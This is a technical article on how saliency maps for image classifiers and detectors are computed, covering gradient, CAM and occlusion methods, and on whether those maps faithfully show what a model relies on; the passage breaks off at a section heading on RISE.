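# Saliency maps for image classifiers and object detectors: how they are made, the iGOS++ algorithm, and whether they show what a model uses

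## What a saliency map is, and what "the model uses this region" can mean

A saliency map is a heatmap over an image that scores each pixel, or each small patch of pixels, by how much it mattered to one output of a computer vision model. These models are neural networks with millions of parameters, and inspecting the parameters gives almost no idea why a network labelled a particular photograph "goldfinch". Researchers and engineers therefore make saliency maps, where a bright patch over the bird's head seems to explain the label. They use the maps to debug models, to find out whether a model relies on watermarks or other accidents of its training data, and to decide whether to trust a prediction.

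The meaning of the bright patch is less settled. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus on what the maps are for. Part of the problem is that "the model uses this region" can mean at least four different things. Some of these claims can be true of a region in an image while the others are false.

### Classifiers and detectors

An image classifier takes an image and returns a probability for each class in a fixed list. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, write $f_c(x)$ for the probability that classifier $f$ gives to class $c$ on image $x$. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. The output doesn't indicate where the object is in the image.

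An object detector also returns locations. Its output is a list of detections. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) represents each detection as a vector containing the corners of a box, an objectness score (the probability that the box contains an object of any class) and a probability for each class. Some detectors don't output an objectness score.

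A two-stage object detector first generates region proposals, which are areas likely to contain an object, then classifies each proposal and adjusts its edges. Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad (2025), in *Explaining What Machines See*, trace this family from R-CNN, which extracted about 2,000 proposals per image and ran a network on every one. Fast R-CNN processed the whole image once and reused the result for all the proposals, and Faster R-CNN added a small network to generate the proposals themselves. A one-stage detector, such as YOLO ("You Only Look Once") or SSD, predicts boxes and classes together in a single pass, without proposals. One-stage detectors are faster but usually a little less accurate.

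Most detectors of either kind produce several boxes for the same object, so they need a measure of how much two boxes overlap. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted sideways by 50, share 5,000 pixels and cover 15,000, so their IoU is one third. A clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and discards others that overlap it too much. Some newer designs skip this step. *Towards Unbiased Source-Free Object Detection via Vision Foundation Models* (2026) explains that DETR predicts the whole set of objects directly. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) describes the same change in the YOLO line, where YOLOv10 was trained to output one box per object.

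IoU is also used to decide which detections count as correct. A hit is a real object for which the detector produced a box of the right class with enough overlap, often an IoU of at least 0.5. A miss is a real object with no such box, and a false alarm is a detection where there is no such object. A miss is harder to explain than a hit or a false alarm because it has no box or score to explain.

### Target score, baseline image and mask

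A saliency map explains one number, the target score. For a classifier this is usually the probability of the predicted class, and for a detector it can be the class score of one detected box. The map depends on which score is chosen. Elisha and colleagues distinguish "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?". The second question is about the difference between two probabilities, and a good map for it would leave out whatever the two breeds share.

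Many methods test a region by removing it. Because a network accepts only complete images, they replace the removed pixels with pixels from a baseline image, which contains almost no evidence for the target. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective by the Oregon State University group behind the iGOS++ algorithm, lists a constant colour, random noise and a heavily blurred copy of the original as the usual baselines. A grey patch creates hard edges that the network may treat as features. A blurred copy avoids these edges, but weak blurring leaves evidence behind, so the group checks that the target score on the blurred image is close to zero.

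A mask $M$ controls the replacement. It is a grid of values from 0 to 1 that mixes the image $x$ with the baseline $\tilde{x}$:

$$\Phi(x, M) = M \odot x + (1 - M) \odot \tilde{x}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. A value of 1 keeps the pixel, 0 replaces it, and values in between blend the two. (Some papers use the opposite convention.)

### Four meanings of "uses"

The weakest claim that "the model uses this region" can make is that a small change in the region changes the target score. This is sensitivity, and the gradient measures it. The partial derivative of the score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel changes. The gradient only describes small changes to the current image, so it does not predict what happens to the score when the region is removed.

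Necessity and sufficiency concern that larger change. A region is necessary if removing it makes the target score collapse, and sufficient if the score stays high when everything else is removed. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) defines both by how a fixed, trained model behaves when someone changes its input, so neither depends on how the model was trained.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) gives exact versions. Let $f_S(x)$ be the average score when the features in a set $S$ keep their values and the others take values from a reference distribution, of which a single baseline image is the simplest case. With the absolute difference as the measure of distance, $S$ is $\epsilon$-sufficient if

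$$|f(x) - f_S(x)| \le \epsilon$$

and $\epsilon$-necessary if

$$|f_{S^c}(x) - f_\emptyset(x)| \le \epsilon$$

where $S^c$ is everything outside $S$ and $f_\emptyset(x)$ is the score with nothing kept. This necessity is demanding: without $S$, the score must fall to about where it would be with no image at all. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, ask only that the predicted class change, which can happen after a modest fall if a rival class was close behind.

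The remaining claim is that the region carries information about the label and that the model learned this information. Whether a region is informative in this sense depends on the whole collection of images. For example, a watermark that appears on most of the dog pictures and few of the cat pictures is informative in that collection, although it has nothing to do with dogs.

### A model with a head and a tail

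A toy model shows how much these meanings can differ. Its input is two numbers, the strength of the evidence for an animal's head and for its tail. Its score is the larger of the two, max(head, tail). In one image, the head's number is 0.9 and the tail's is 0.8, so the score is 0.9. Removing a part sets its number to 0.

| | Head | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the score (sensitivity) | 1 | 0 |
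| Score after removing this part (necessity) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Score with this part alone (sufficiency) | 0.9 | 0.8 |

A gradient map colours the head and leaves the tail blank. A map of how far the score falls when each part is removed is pale everywhere, with 0.1 for the head and 0 for the tail, because the remaining part keeps the score high. A map of the score that each part achieves alone is bright in both places. The tail never ranks above the head in this example, but it appears anywhere from irrelevant to almost as important, depending on the map. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, each part is sufficient on its own, neither is necessary, and the pair is both sufficient and necessary.

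The gradient map can also reverse here when the score barely changes. If the tail's evidence rises from 0.8 to 0.91, the score changes by only 0.01, but the gradient becomes 1 for the tail and 0 for the head.

Changing the colours would not fix this, because a heatmap gives each part only one number. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that heatmap explanations assume the parts of an input contribute independently. In the toy model, the drops in score from removing each part separately add up to 0.1, but removing both parts together lowers the score by 0.9. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* addresses this by searching for a region with a low weighted average of the two gaps in its definitions. With equal weights, the average gap is 0.4 for the head alone, 0.5 for the tail alone, and 0 for the pair. A search for sufficiency alone could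 stop at the head, since the head already reproduces the full score. iGOS++ combines sufficiency and necessity in a similar way in its search for a mask.

Trained networks behave like this too. The Oregon State retrospective shows a school bus that a network recognises from a small patch, although removing that patch barely lowers the network's confidence. Shitole and colleagues divided each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into a 7 by 7 grid and searched for small sets of patches that alone kept at least 90% of the original confidence of VGGNet, a convolutional network. For 80% of the images, ten patches or fewer, at most about a fifth of the area, were enough.

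These sizes depend heavily on the criterion for sufficiency. Under the 90% rule, the toy model's tail would narrowly fail, since it would need 0.81. Kelly and Chockler required only that the top class stay the same, and their sufficient regions averaged about 4% of the image across three networks. One of these regions, for a washbasin, had a confidence of 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the full image. Matching the original confidence took about 53% of the image on average. They also found that a sufficient region can stop being sufficient when more of the image is restored. In one example, a fragment of a ladybird was classified correctly, but adding a few pixels changed the classification to newt, and the whole image was again classified as a ladybird. This cannot happen in the toy model, because adding evidence never lowers a maximum.

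The table has no row for informativeness, and no further experiment on this one image could measure it, because the network does the same arithmetic on the image whether or not the tail distinguishes this species from others. This may be the only species in the training data with such a tail, or every species may have one and the network's response to it may be an accident of training.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a case where even an ideal model depends on an input unrelated to the label. The label is $y$, and the model receives two inputs, $x_1 = y - x_2$ and the unrelated input $x_2$. For example, $x_1$ could be the brightness of an object under a shadow and $x_2$ the depth of the shadow. The best model adds the two and recovers $y$ exactly. Its gradient is 1 for both inputs, and erasing $x_2$ spoils the answer, yet $x_2$ alone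 gives no information about the label. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. Haufe and colleagues conclude that such examples call into question the notion of a model "using a feature". A narrower conclusion seems enough, namely that the model does depend on the shadow, but this dependence is not evidence that shadows are associated with the label.

Finding out what a model learned therefore requires other data. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on pictures where 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carried a watermark. On new pictures of the same kind, the networks scored 0.92 on AUROC, a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the watermark appeared equally often on both animals, the score fell to 0.79. This drop is the evidence that the networks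 had learned the watermark as a shortcut, and the researchers found it by comparing scores on different sets of images, without using a saliency map.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg, writing about language models, distinguish two qualities of an explanation that people often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model does, and plausibility is how convincing it is to a person.

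A faithful map differs from the one a person would expect whenever the model relies on something a person would not. Petsiuk and colleagues found detectors that depended on ski poles to detect skis, and on a tap outside the bounding box to detect a sink. A map that is brightest on the poles is faithful to the detector, even though it looks like a mistake to anyone expecting the skis to be highlighted. A neat outline of the skis would look better but would hide the detector's dependence on context.

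The Oregon State group found a more serious case in a network that classified chest X-rays for COVID-19. Some iGOS++ maps concentrated on a printed character in the corner of the image. When the group blurred the chest but left the character intact, the network still classified the image as COVID-19, so for some patients the character was sufficient for that classification. Removing the characters from the data substantially improved the network's performance on new images. A reviewer who rejected medically implausible maps would have discarded the ones that revealed this problem.

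Comparing maps with human annotations carries the same risk. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) made saliency maps for a brain-scan classifier with about 98% accuracy, and measured how strongly the maps concentrated inside the tumour outlines. A uniform map would score 1. The median score was 4.20 for meningiomas and 1.73 for gliomas, although the two kinds of tumour were of similar size. Gliomas have blurred margins and surrounding swelling, and the researchers suggest that the classifier may rely on signs outside the outline. If so, the glioma maps scored low because they correctly showed what the classifier uses. The researchers did not confirm this by removing the surrounding tissue, so the low score could also mean that the maps are poor.

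Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot rate faithfulness, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also warn against judging faithfulness by how well users perform a task with the help of explanations. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though the highlights had no connection with how it reached its answers. Usefulness therefore needs its own tests, including tests of simulatability, a person's ability to predict the model's output on new or altered images.

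A claim that a map is faithful also needs to state what "uses" means. The gradient map of the head-and-tail model shows sensitivity perfectly but is misleading about sufficiency. The common automatic measures also differ in which meaning they are closer to testing. The deletion score, which tracks the target score as the highest-ranked pixels are removed, is closer to measuring necessity. The insertion score, which tracks the target score as those pixels are added back to a baseline image, is closer to measuring sufficiency. The same difficulty arises in research on language models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers can assess it only through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method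 to be faithful on every input, and propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

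## Maps computed from gradients

Developers train neural networks with backpropagation, which computes derivatives layer by layer from the output back towards the input. During training, these are derivatives of the network's error with respect to its parameters. A saliency method can instead start from the target score and run backpropagation all the way to the image, which gives the derivative of that score with respect to every pixel at once. Gradient maps therefore take less compute than maps made by removing regions one at a time, which require running the network again for each region.

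The gradient measures only sensitivity. Most gradient methods use it to try to support a stronger claim, usually about how much a region contributed to the score.

### The input gradient

In a linear model the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, $S(x) = w^\top x + b$, and the size of each weight shows how strongly the score depends on that pixel. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the weights of this approximation as a saliency map. They are the gradient of the score for class $c$:

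$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

A colour pixel has three derivatives, one each for red, green and blue, and the map keeps the largest in absolute value. The procedure takes one forward pass to compute the score and one backward pass.

$S_c$ is the raw class score, before the network's final step, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities. The choice matters because the probability of one class can rise when only the scores of the others fall. Simonyan and colleagues gave this reason for using raw scores in a companion method that generates typical images of a class.

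Simonyan et al. described the bright pixels as the ones that need to change least to affect the score most, and expected them to lie on the object. To check this, they turned the maps into bounding boxes and entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, which allowed five guesses per image. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but their network was trained only on image labels, while the winner's was also trained on boxes. Gradient maps therefore contain information about where objects are. Box accuracy cannot show whether the network relied on those pixels, for the reasons given earlier about comparing maps with human annotations.

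### Noise and SmoothGrad

Gradient maps usually look grainy, with bright pixels scattered over the image. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) considered whether this is because the scattered pixels are central to the network's decision or because the derivatives fluctuate so sharply that their values at any one image mean little. They moved in tiny steps between two images that a person could not tell apart. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed significantly.

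Their remedy is to add random noise to the image many times and average the gradient maps:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

*SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise* recommends a noise level $\sigma$ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and reports little change beyond $n = 50$ samples. Computing a map with 50 samples takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes instead of one of each.

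SmoothGrad still measures sensitivity, but averages it over images close to the original. In the head-and-tail model, whose score is max(head, tail), suppose the head's evidence is 0.9 and the tail's rises from 0.8 to 0.91. The plain gradient jumps from the head to the tail, while SmoothGrad changes gradually. Before the rise, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 makes the tail larger than the head in about 24% of samples, so SmoothGrad's values are about 0.76 for the head and 0.24 for the tail. After the rise, they are about 0.47 and 0.53.

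Smilkov and colleagues judged the smoother maps by eye, on a random sample of 200 images, because they knew of no ground truth to measure against. The maps look better, which is evidence of plausibility. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that the averaging also adds some noise, because some noisy samples contain pixel values outside the valid range, such as darker than black. It puts the proportion of this added noise as high as 12.6%.

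### Changing the backward pass

Other methods get cleaner maps by altering backpropagation itself. Most image networks contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In ordinary backpropagation, a derivative passes back through a ReLU if the unit's input was positive, and becomes 0 if it was not. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced, also sets every negative derivative to 0 when it reaches a ReLU:

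$$R^{\text{in}} = \mathbf{1}[z > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R^{\text{out}} > 0]\;R^{\text{out}}$$

where $z$ is the unit's input, $R^{\text{out}}$ is the signal arriving from the layer above and $R^{\text{in}}$ is the signal passed down. The aim is to show what in an image activates a unit, without interference from neurons that lower its activation. The cost is the same as for the plain gradient, and the maps are much sharper.

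However, the result is no longer a gradient, as Springenberg and colleagues note. For example, a network could compute ReLU(x) twice and subtract one copy from the other. Its score is always 0, so x has no influence on it, and the gradient is correctly 0. For a positive x, guided backpropagation keeps the derivative of 1 from the copy with the plus sign and discards the −1 from the other. It therefore assigns x a value of 1, which fits none of the four meanings of "uses".

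The problem also appears in real networks. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) presents guided backpropagation maps for "cat" and "dog" on a photograph of both animals, and the two maps are nearly identical. When crowd workers had to choose which of two classes in an image a map depicted, they were right 44% of the time. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) reviews work in which guided backpropagation partly reconstructed the input image, and randomisation tests in which its maps stayed convincing after researchers scrambled the network's parameters.

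Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also replaces the ordinary backward pass. It starts with the whole score at the output and redistributes it, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. Draelos and Carin explain that one common version is equivalent to multiplying each pixel by a modified gradient, which uses the ratio of output to input at each nonlinear unit instead of the slope. LRP takes a single backward pass and aims to measure contribution, the share of the score that each pixel accounts for.

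The shares depend on the network's structure as well as on the function it computes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) presents two small networks that produce the same output for every input but receive different LRP values. The difference therefore cannot reflect how the score responds to the image.

### Integrated gradients and completeness

Another weakness of plain gradients is that they can miss a necessary input when the score levels off. For example, the score $f(x) = \min(1, x)$ rises with its single input until $x = 1$ and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so a gradient map would leave the input blank. But the input is necessary, because replacing it with a baseline of 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0.

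Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to avoid this. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline image $x'$ to the actual image $x$ and collects the gradients on the way. The value for pixel $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the score.

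This agreement holds in general. The values for all the pixels add up to the difference between the score on the image and the score on the baseline:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

An attribution method is complete if its pixel values add up to the difference between the model's score for the image and its score for a baseline image. Integrated gradients is complete because, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the score's gradient along a path from the baseline to the image gives the total change in score. If the baseline's score is near 0, the pixel values add up to approximately the image's whole score.

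A program approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, so one map takes 20 to 300 forward and backward passes. If the values do not add up to the change in the score, as completeness requires, the sum needs more points.

Completeness fixes the sum of the values but not how it is divided among the inputs. In the head-and-tail model with a baseline of 0, the head is larger than the tail at every point on the straight path, so integrated gradients assigns 0.9 to the head and 0 to the tail, even though the tail alone could produce a score of 0.8. An input can also get 0 when the score depends on it. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, where integrated gradients assigns the whole score of 1 to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$,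 although removing $x_2$ would also reduce the score to 0. A region with a value of 0 can therefore be nearly sufficient or necessary for the score. Like LRP, integrated gradients is meant to measure contribution, which differs from both sufficiency and necessity.

The Shapley value, a rival method from game theory, adds the features to the baseline one at a time, records how much the score rises at each addition, and averages the rises over all possible orders. For the minimum it assigns 0.5 to each input, and for the head-and-tail model 0.5 to the head and 0.4 to the tail. These values are complete too. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective. Their method takes less computation, because an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and far too many orders to try. SHAP, a widely used family of methods, approximates Shapley values.

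The case for integrated gradients rests on a list of axioms. They include completeness and the requirements that networks computing the same function get the same map, that an input with no influence gets 0, and that inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal shares. Among methods that add up gradients along a single path, only the one that uses a straight path satisfies all the axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, describes several sets of axioms that lead to the same formula, but notes that each fixes the type of method and the path in advance.

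The choice of baseline is another assumption, and it can hide pixels the classifier used. The formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, so any pixel that equals the baseline receives 0. With the usual black baseline, the map for a black ball on a white background is blank over the ball, even if the classifier relied on the ball's colour.

Maps from integrated gradients are often noisy as well. Some methods change the path, for example by starting from a heavily blurred image and gradually sharpening it. *IDGI* (Yang, Wang and Bilgic, 2023) traces part of the noise to the summation. At each point on the path, integrated gradients multiplies the gradient by the next step, pixel by pixel. The part of the step at right angles to the gradient leaves the score unchanged, but it adds positive values to some pixels and negative values to others. IDGI removes this part by dividing each step's change in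 the score among the pixels in proportion to their squared gradients. Across 11 classifiers, it improved the results of three versions of integrated gradients on a range of measures.

The correction can produce values that don't match the effect of removing an input. For the score $x_1 + x_2$, with inputs 3 and 1 and a baseline of 0, integrated gradients assigns 3 and 1, which is what each input adds. IDGI assigns 2 and 2 because the two gradients are equal. These values still sum to the score of 4, but removing the first input would lower the score by 3 and removing the second would lower it by 1.

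### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju et al.) stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. Each layer of a convolutional network outputs a stack of grids, called feature maps. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern is present at each place in the image. The patterns in the last convolutional layer are the most abstract, such as parts of objects, but the grids still preserve their rough location.

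Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map $k$ at cell $(i, j)$, and let $y^c$ be the raw score for class $c$. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient over the $Z$ cells of each feature map to get a single weight:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative totals to 0:

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\right)$$

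The last step keeps only evidence for the class, and the program then enlarges the grid to the size of the image. Computing a map takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Any differentiable output can replace $y^c$, including the class score of one detected box, although detectors raise problems of their own.

Grad-CAM maps are coarse because they have one value for each cell of the feature map. In VGG, a common classifier, the last convolutional feature map for an image of 224 by 224 pixels is 14 by 14, so each cell corresponds to a square of 16 by 16 pixels. Enlarging the map produces smooth blobs without adding detail. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues point out that no change to the weights can remove this limit. They combined layers of different resolutions, which raised the share of maps whose brightest point fell on the target by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects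 and by 1 point for the largest.

Multiplying an activation by a gradient estimates how much the cell contributes to the score, compared with an activation of 0. Grad-CAM therefore also targets contribution, but it uses a gradient averaged over the whole grid. To test the maps, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images and measured how the score changed, which is close to a test of necessity. The score changes had a rank correlation of 0.254 with the Grad-CAM maps and 0.168 with the guided backpropagation maps. They took this as evidence that Grad-CAM was more faithful than the alternatives. A correlation of 0.25 is still weak, so a reader could not confidently predict from such a map which patches the score depends on.

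### The averaging flaw and HiResCAM

Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each feature map, which discards information about where they are large. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the two cells in a single feature map, with activations [1, 1] and gradients [2, 0]. The first cell contributes 2 × 1 = 2 to the score and the second contributes nothing. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 1, multiplies both activations by that average, and produces the map [1, 1]. If the second activation were 3, the map would be [1, 3], which is brightest at the cell that contributes nothing.

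Draelos and Carin repair this by leaving out the average. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the feature maps:

$$L^c_{\text{HiRes}} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

In the example it gives [2, 0] for either value of the second activation.

HiResCAM is guaranteed to show how much each cell of the feature map contributes to the class score if a single fully connected layer, one that computes weighted sums of all its inputs, follows the last convolutional layer. The score is then a constant plus a sum of weights times activations, and each cell's value in the map, before any rescaling, is exactly its part of that sum. Each cell depends on a wide area of the image through the earlier layers, so placing its value over one square of pixels is still an approximation.

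For many common networks, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map at the last convolutional layer, apart from scaling. ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet average each feature map to one number before the final layer, so the gradient is the same in every cell of a feature map and averaging it loses nothing. To compare the two methods, Draelos and Carin had to build variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the averaging step. For networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG, neither method is guaranteed to show what the network uses.

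They found that the flawed Grad-CAM maps looked more convincing. Crowd workers compared 250 pairs of maps and, for most classes, judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. On the ResNet variant, Grad-CAM also overlapped better with outlines of the objects, with an average IoU of 31.8% compared with 29.1% for HiResCAM. Since HiResCAM shows the actual terms of the score in these networks, its lower overlap suggests that the networks partly relied on background. On chest scans, for two lung findings, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs but Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall, which wrongly implied that the model was relying on irrelevant areas.

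Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues analyse the flaw by arranging the gradients in a matrix with one row per cell and one column per feature map. Averaging approximates this matrix with one whose rows are all the same. They prove that this approximation is never better than the best one built from a single spatial pattern, and that it is equally good only if that pattern is uniform. Their method estimates the dominant patterns from the gradients, and HiResCAM is the limiting case that keeps all of them. In the two-cell example, one pattern is enough to recover [2, 0]. On brain scans, HiResCAM was the strongest of the eight existing methods they tested. Their method's maps concentrated on tumours 14.4% more strongly than HiResCAM's, but this measures localisation rather than faithfulness.

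### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves that, for many questions about a model, completeness does not guarantee that a map is reliable. These questions concern whether the score rises or falls, or changes at all, when one feature moves a little from its current value. Someone checking whether a network responds to the pixels of a watermark, for example, needs to know whether the score changes at all.

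Three scores that depend on a single input $x$ show the difficulty. Each score is 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 2$.

| Score | Behaviour near x = 2 | Gradient | Complete attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, x) | flat | 0 | 1 |
| x/2 | rising | 0.5 | 1 |
| x up to 1.5, then 3 − x | falling | −1 | 1 |

With only one input, completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference between the two scores, which is 1 in every row. The attribution therefore doesn't show whether a larger $x$ would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged, but the gradient does.

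The theorem extends this to models with many features. It covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete in their sense if

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu} f(X)$$

where $\Phi_j$ is the attribution to feature $j$ and $\mu$ is a distribution of baselines, which may consist of a single image. A method is linear if it treats separate features separately. Whenever a model is a sum of functions of single features, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, the attribution to feature $j$ must be the same as if $f_j$ were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both conditions.

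The theorem also assumes a rich class of models. For any behaviour of interest in the neighbourhood of a feature's current value, the class must contain models that show this behaviour there and follow simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition because they can reproduce any piecewise linear function. The baseline must also lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood, as a black image normally does.

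The proof uses a model that depends only on feature $j$. Linearity and completeness together fix the attribution at $f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E} f_j(X_j)$. Changing the model further from $x_j$, where the baseline lies, can give the second term any value while leaving the model unchanged near $x_j$. The attribution can therefore take any value too, so for every behaviour near the image and every attribution, some model in the class has both.

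Suppose a user looks at the attribution and decides whether the score is flat or rising near the image. Let $p_0$ be the user's lowest probability of being right over all the flat models, and $p_1$ the lowest over all the rising ones. The theorem states that

$$p_0 + p_1 \le 1$$

A coin toss, which ignores the attribution, achieves 0.5 and 0.5, and no method of interpreting a complete and linear attribution can guarantee better results. For small enough changes, however, the plain gradient perfectly distinguishes flat models from steep ones.

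### How far the theorem reaches

This worst-case result shows that some networks will mislead any reader of the attributions, but it does not establish whether networks trained on real images are among them. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that training might give models enough structure to help, but their calculation and experiments suggest that it often does not. The calculation uses scores of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random. For a suitable baseline, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the direction of the slope between a quarter and half of the time.

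They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of which contained small images. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output rose or fell, and whether it changed more than usual. Then they tried to predict these results from the attributions. Predictions from SHAP and integrated gradients were almost always close to random guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (a method that fits a simple linear model around one input) sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

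The image result is more troubling here because it covers methods that the theorem does not. But the experiment tested individual pixels, ten at a time, whereas people read saliency maps by region. A map could fail to predict the effect of one pixel and still correctly mark an area whose removal would change the model's output.

The theorem also mostly does not cover large changes. It concerns a neighbourhood that does not contain the whole baseline, whereas necessity and sufficiency concern what happens when pixels take their baseline values. In the single-input example, the attribution of 1 equals the drop in score when the input is removed. With several inputs the two can differ, as the maximum and minimum above showed, but this is because of how the method divides the score, not because of the theorem. The theorem does not cover plain gradients or IDGI, because neither is both complete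 and linear, but that does not make them reliable.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof, in the language Lean, that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated. The argument starts from the fact that several models can perform equally well while relying on different features. Bilodeau and colleagues address a different problem, what an attribution reveals about one fixed model, so correcting for correlation would not solve it.

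Their own alternative is to decide on a question first and then put it to the model directly. To find out whether a network responds to a feature, one can change the feature at random within the chosen range, run the network each time, and check whether the output ever moves by more than a threshold $\varepsilon$. This never reports a dependence that is absent. If the score cannot change faster than a known rate $L$, and the range is $\delta$, the probability of detecting a real dependence after $n$ runs is at least

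$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, a range of 5% and a threshold of 1%, five runs have about a 92% chance of detecting a dependence on one pixel. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a ten-pixel watermark needs roughly 20,000 runs. A full photograph would need too many to be practical.

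Methods that search for a mask are a practical compromise, because they measure the network's output on altered images but test only a small part of the possible alterations. Bilodeau and colleagues list several, including iGOS++, that outperform integrated gradients and SHAP on many tasks, but note that nobody has proved mathematically when they are reliable. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that gradient methods need little computation but do not directly measure a region's causal effect on the output. In their comparisons, the best insertion and deletion results come from methods that search over masked images.

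## Maps found by masking parts of the image

The most direct way to test whether a classifier depends on a region of an image is to cover the region and run the classifier again. An image has too many possible regions to try them all, so masking methods differ mainly in how they choose which to try.

### Sliding patches

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. This method, called occlusion, maps how far the probability falls when each part of the image is covered. On a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the prediction changed to "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. On a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional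 layer responded to text on the bodywork, but covering a wheel lowered the probability most. A strong activation inside the network therefore does not reliably show what the output depends on.

Occlusion tests whether a square of the image is necessary, and the result depends on the square's size. Selvaraju and colleagues compared squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and found that 35 pixels was a good compromise between sharp and smooth maps. The network runs once for each position of the square, so moving a 64-pixel square 8 pixels at a time across an image of 224 by 224 pixels takes 441 runs.

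Covering a single square also misses evidence when either of two parts is enough for a high score. In the head-and-tail model, the score is the larger of 0.9 for the head and 0.8 for the tail, so covering the head lowers it only to 0.8 and covering the tail doesn't change it.

### RISE: averaging over random masks

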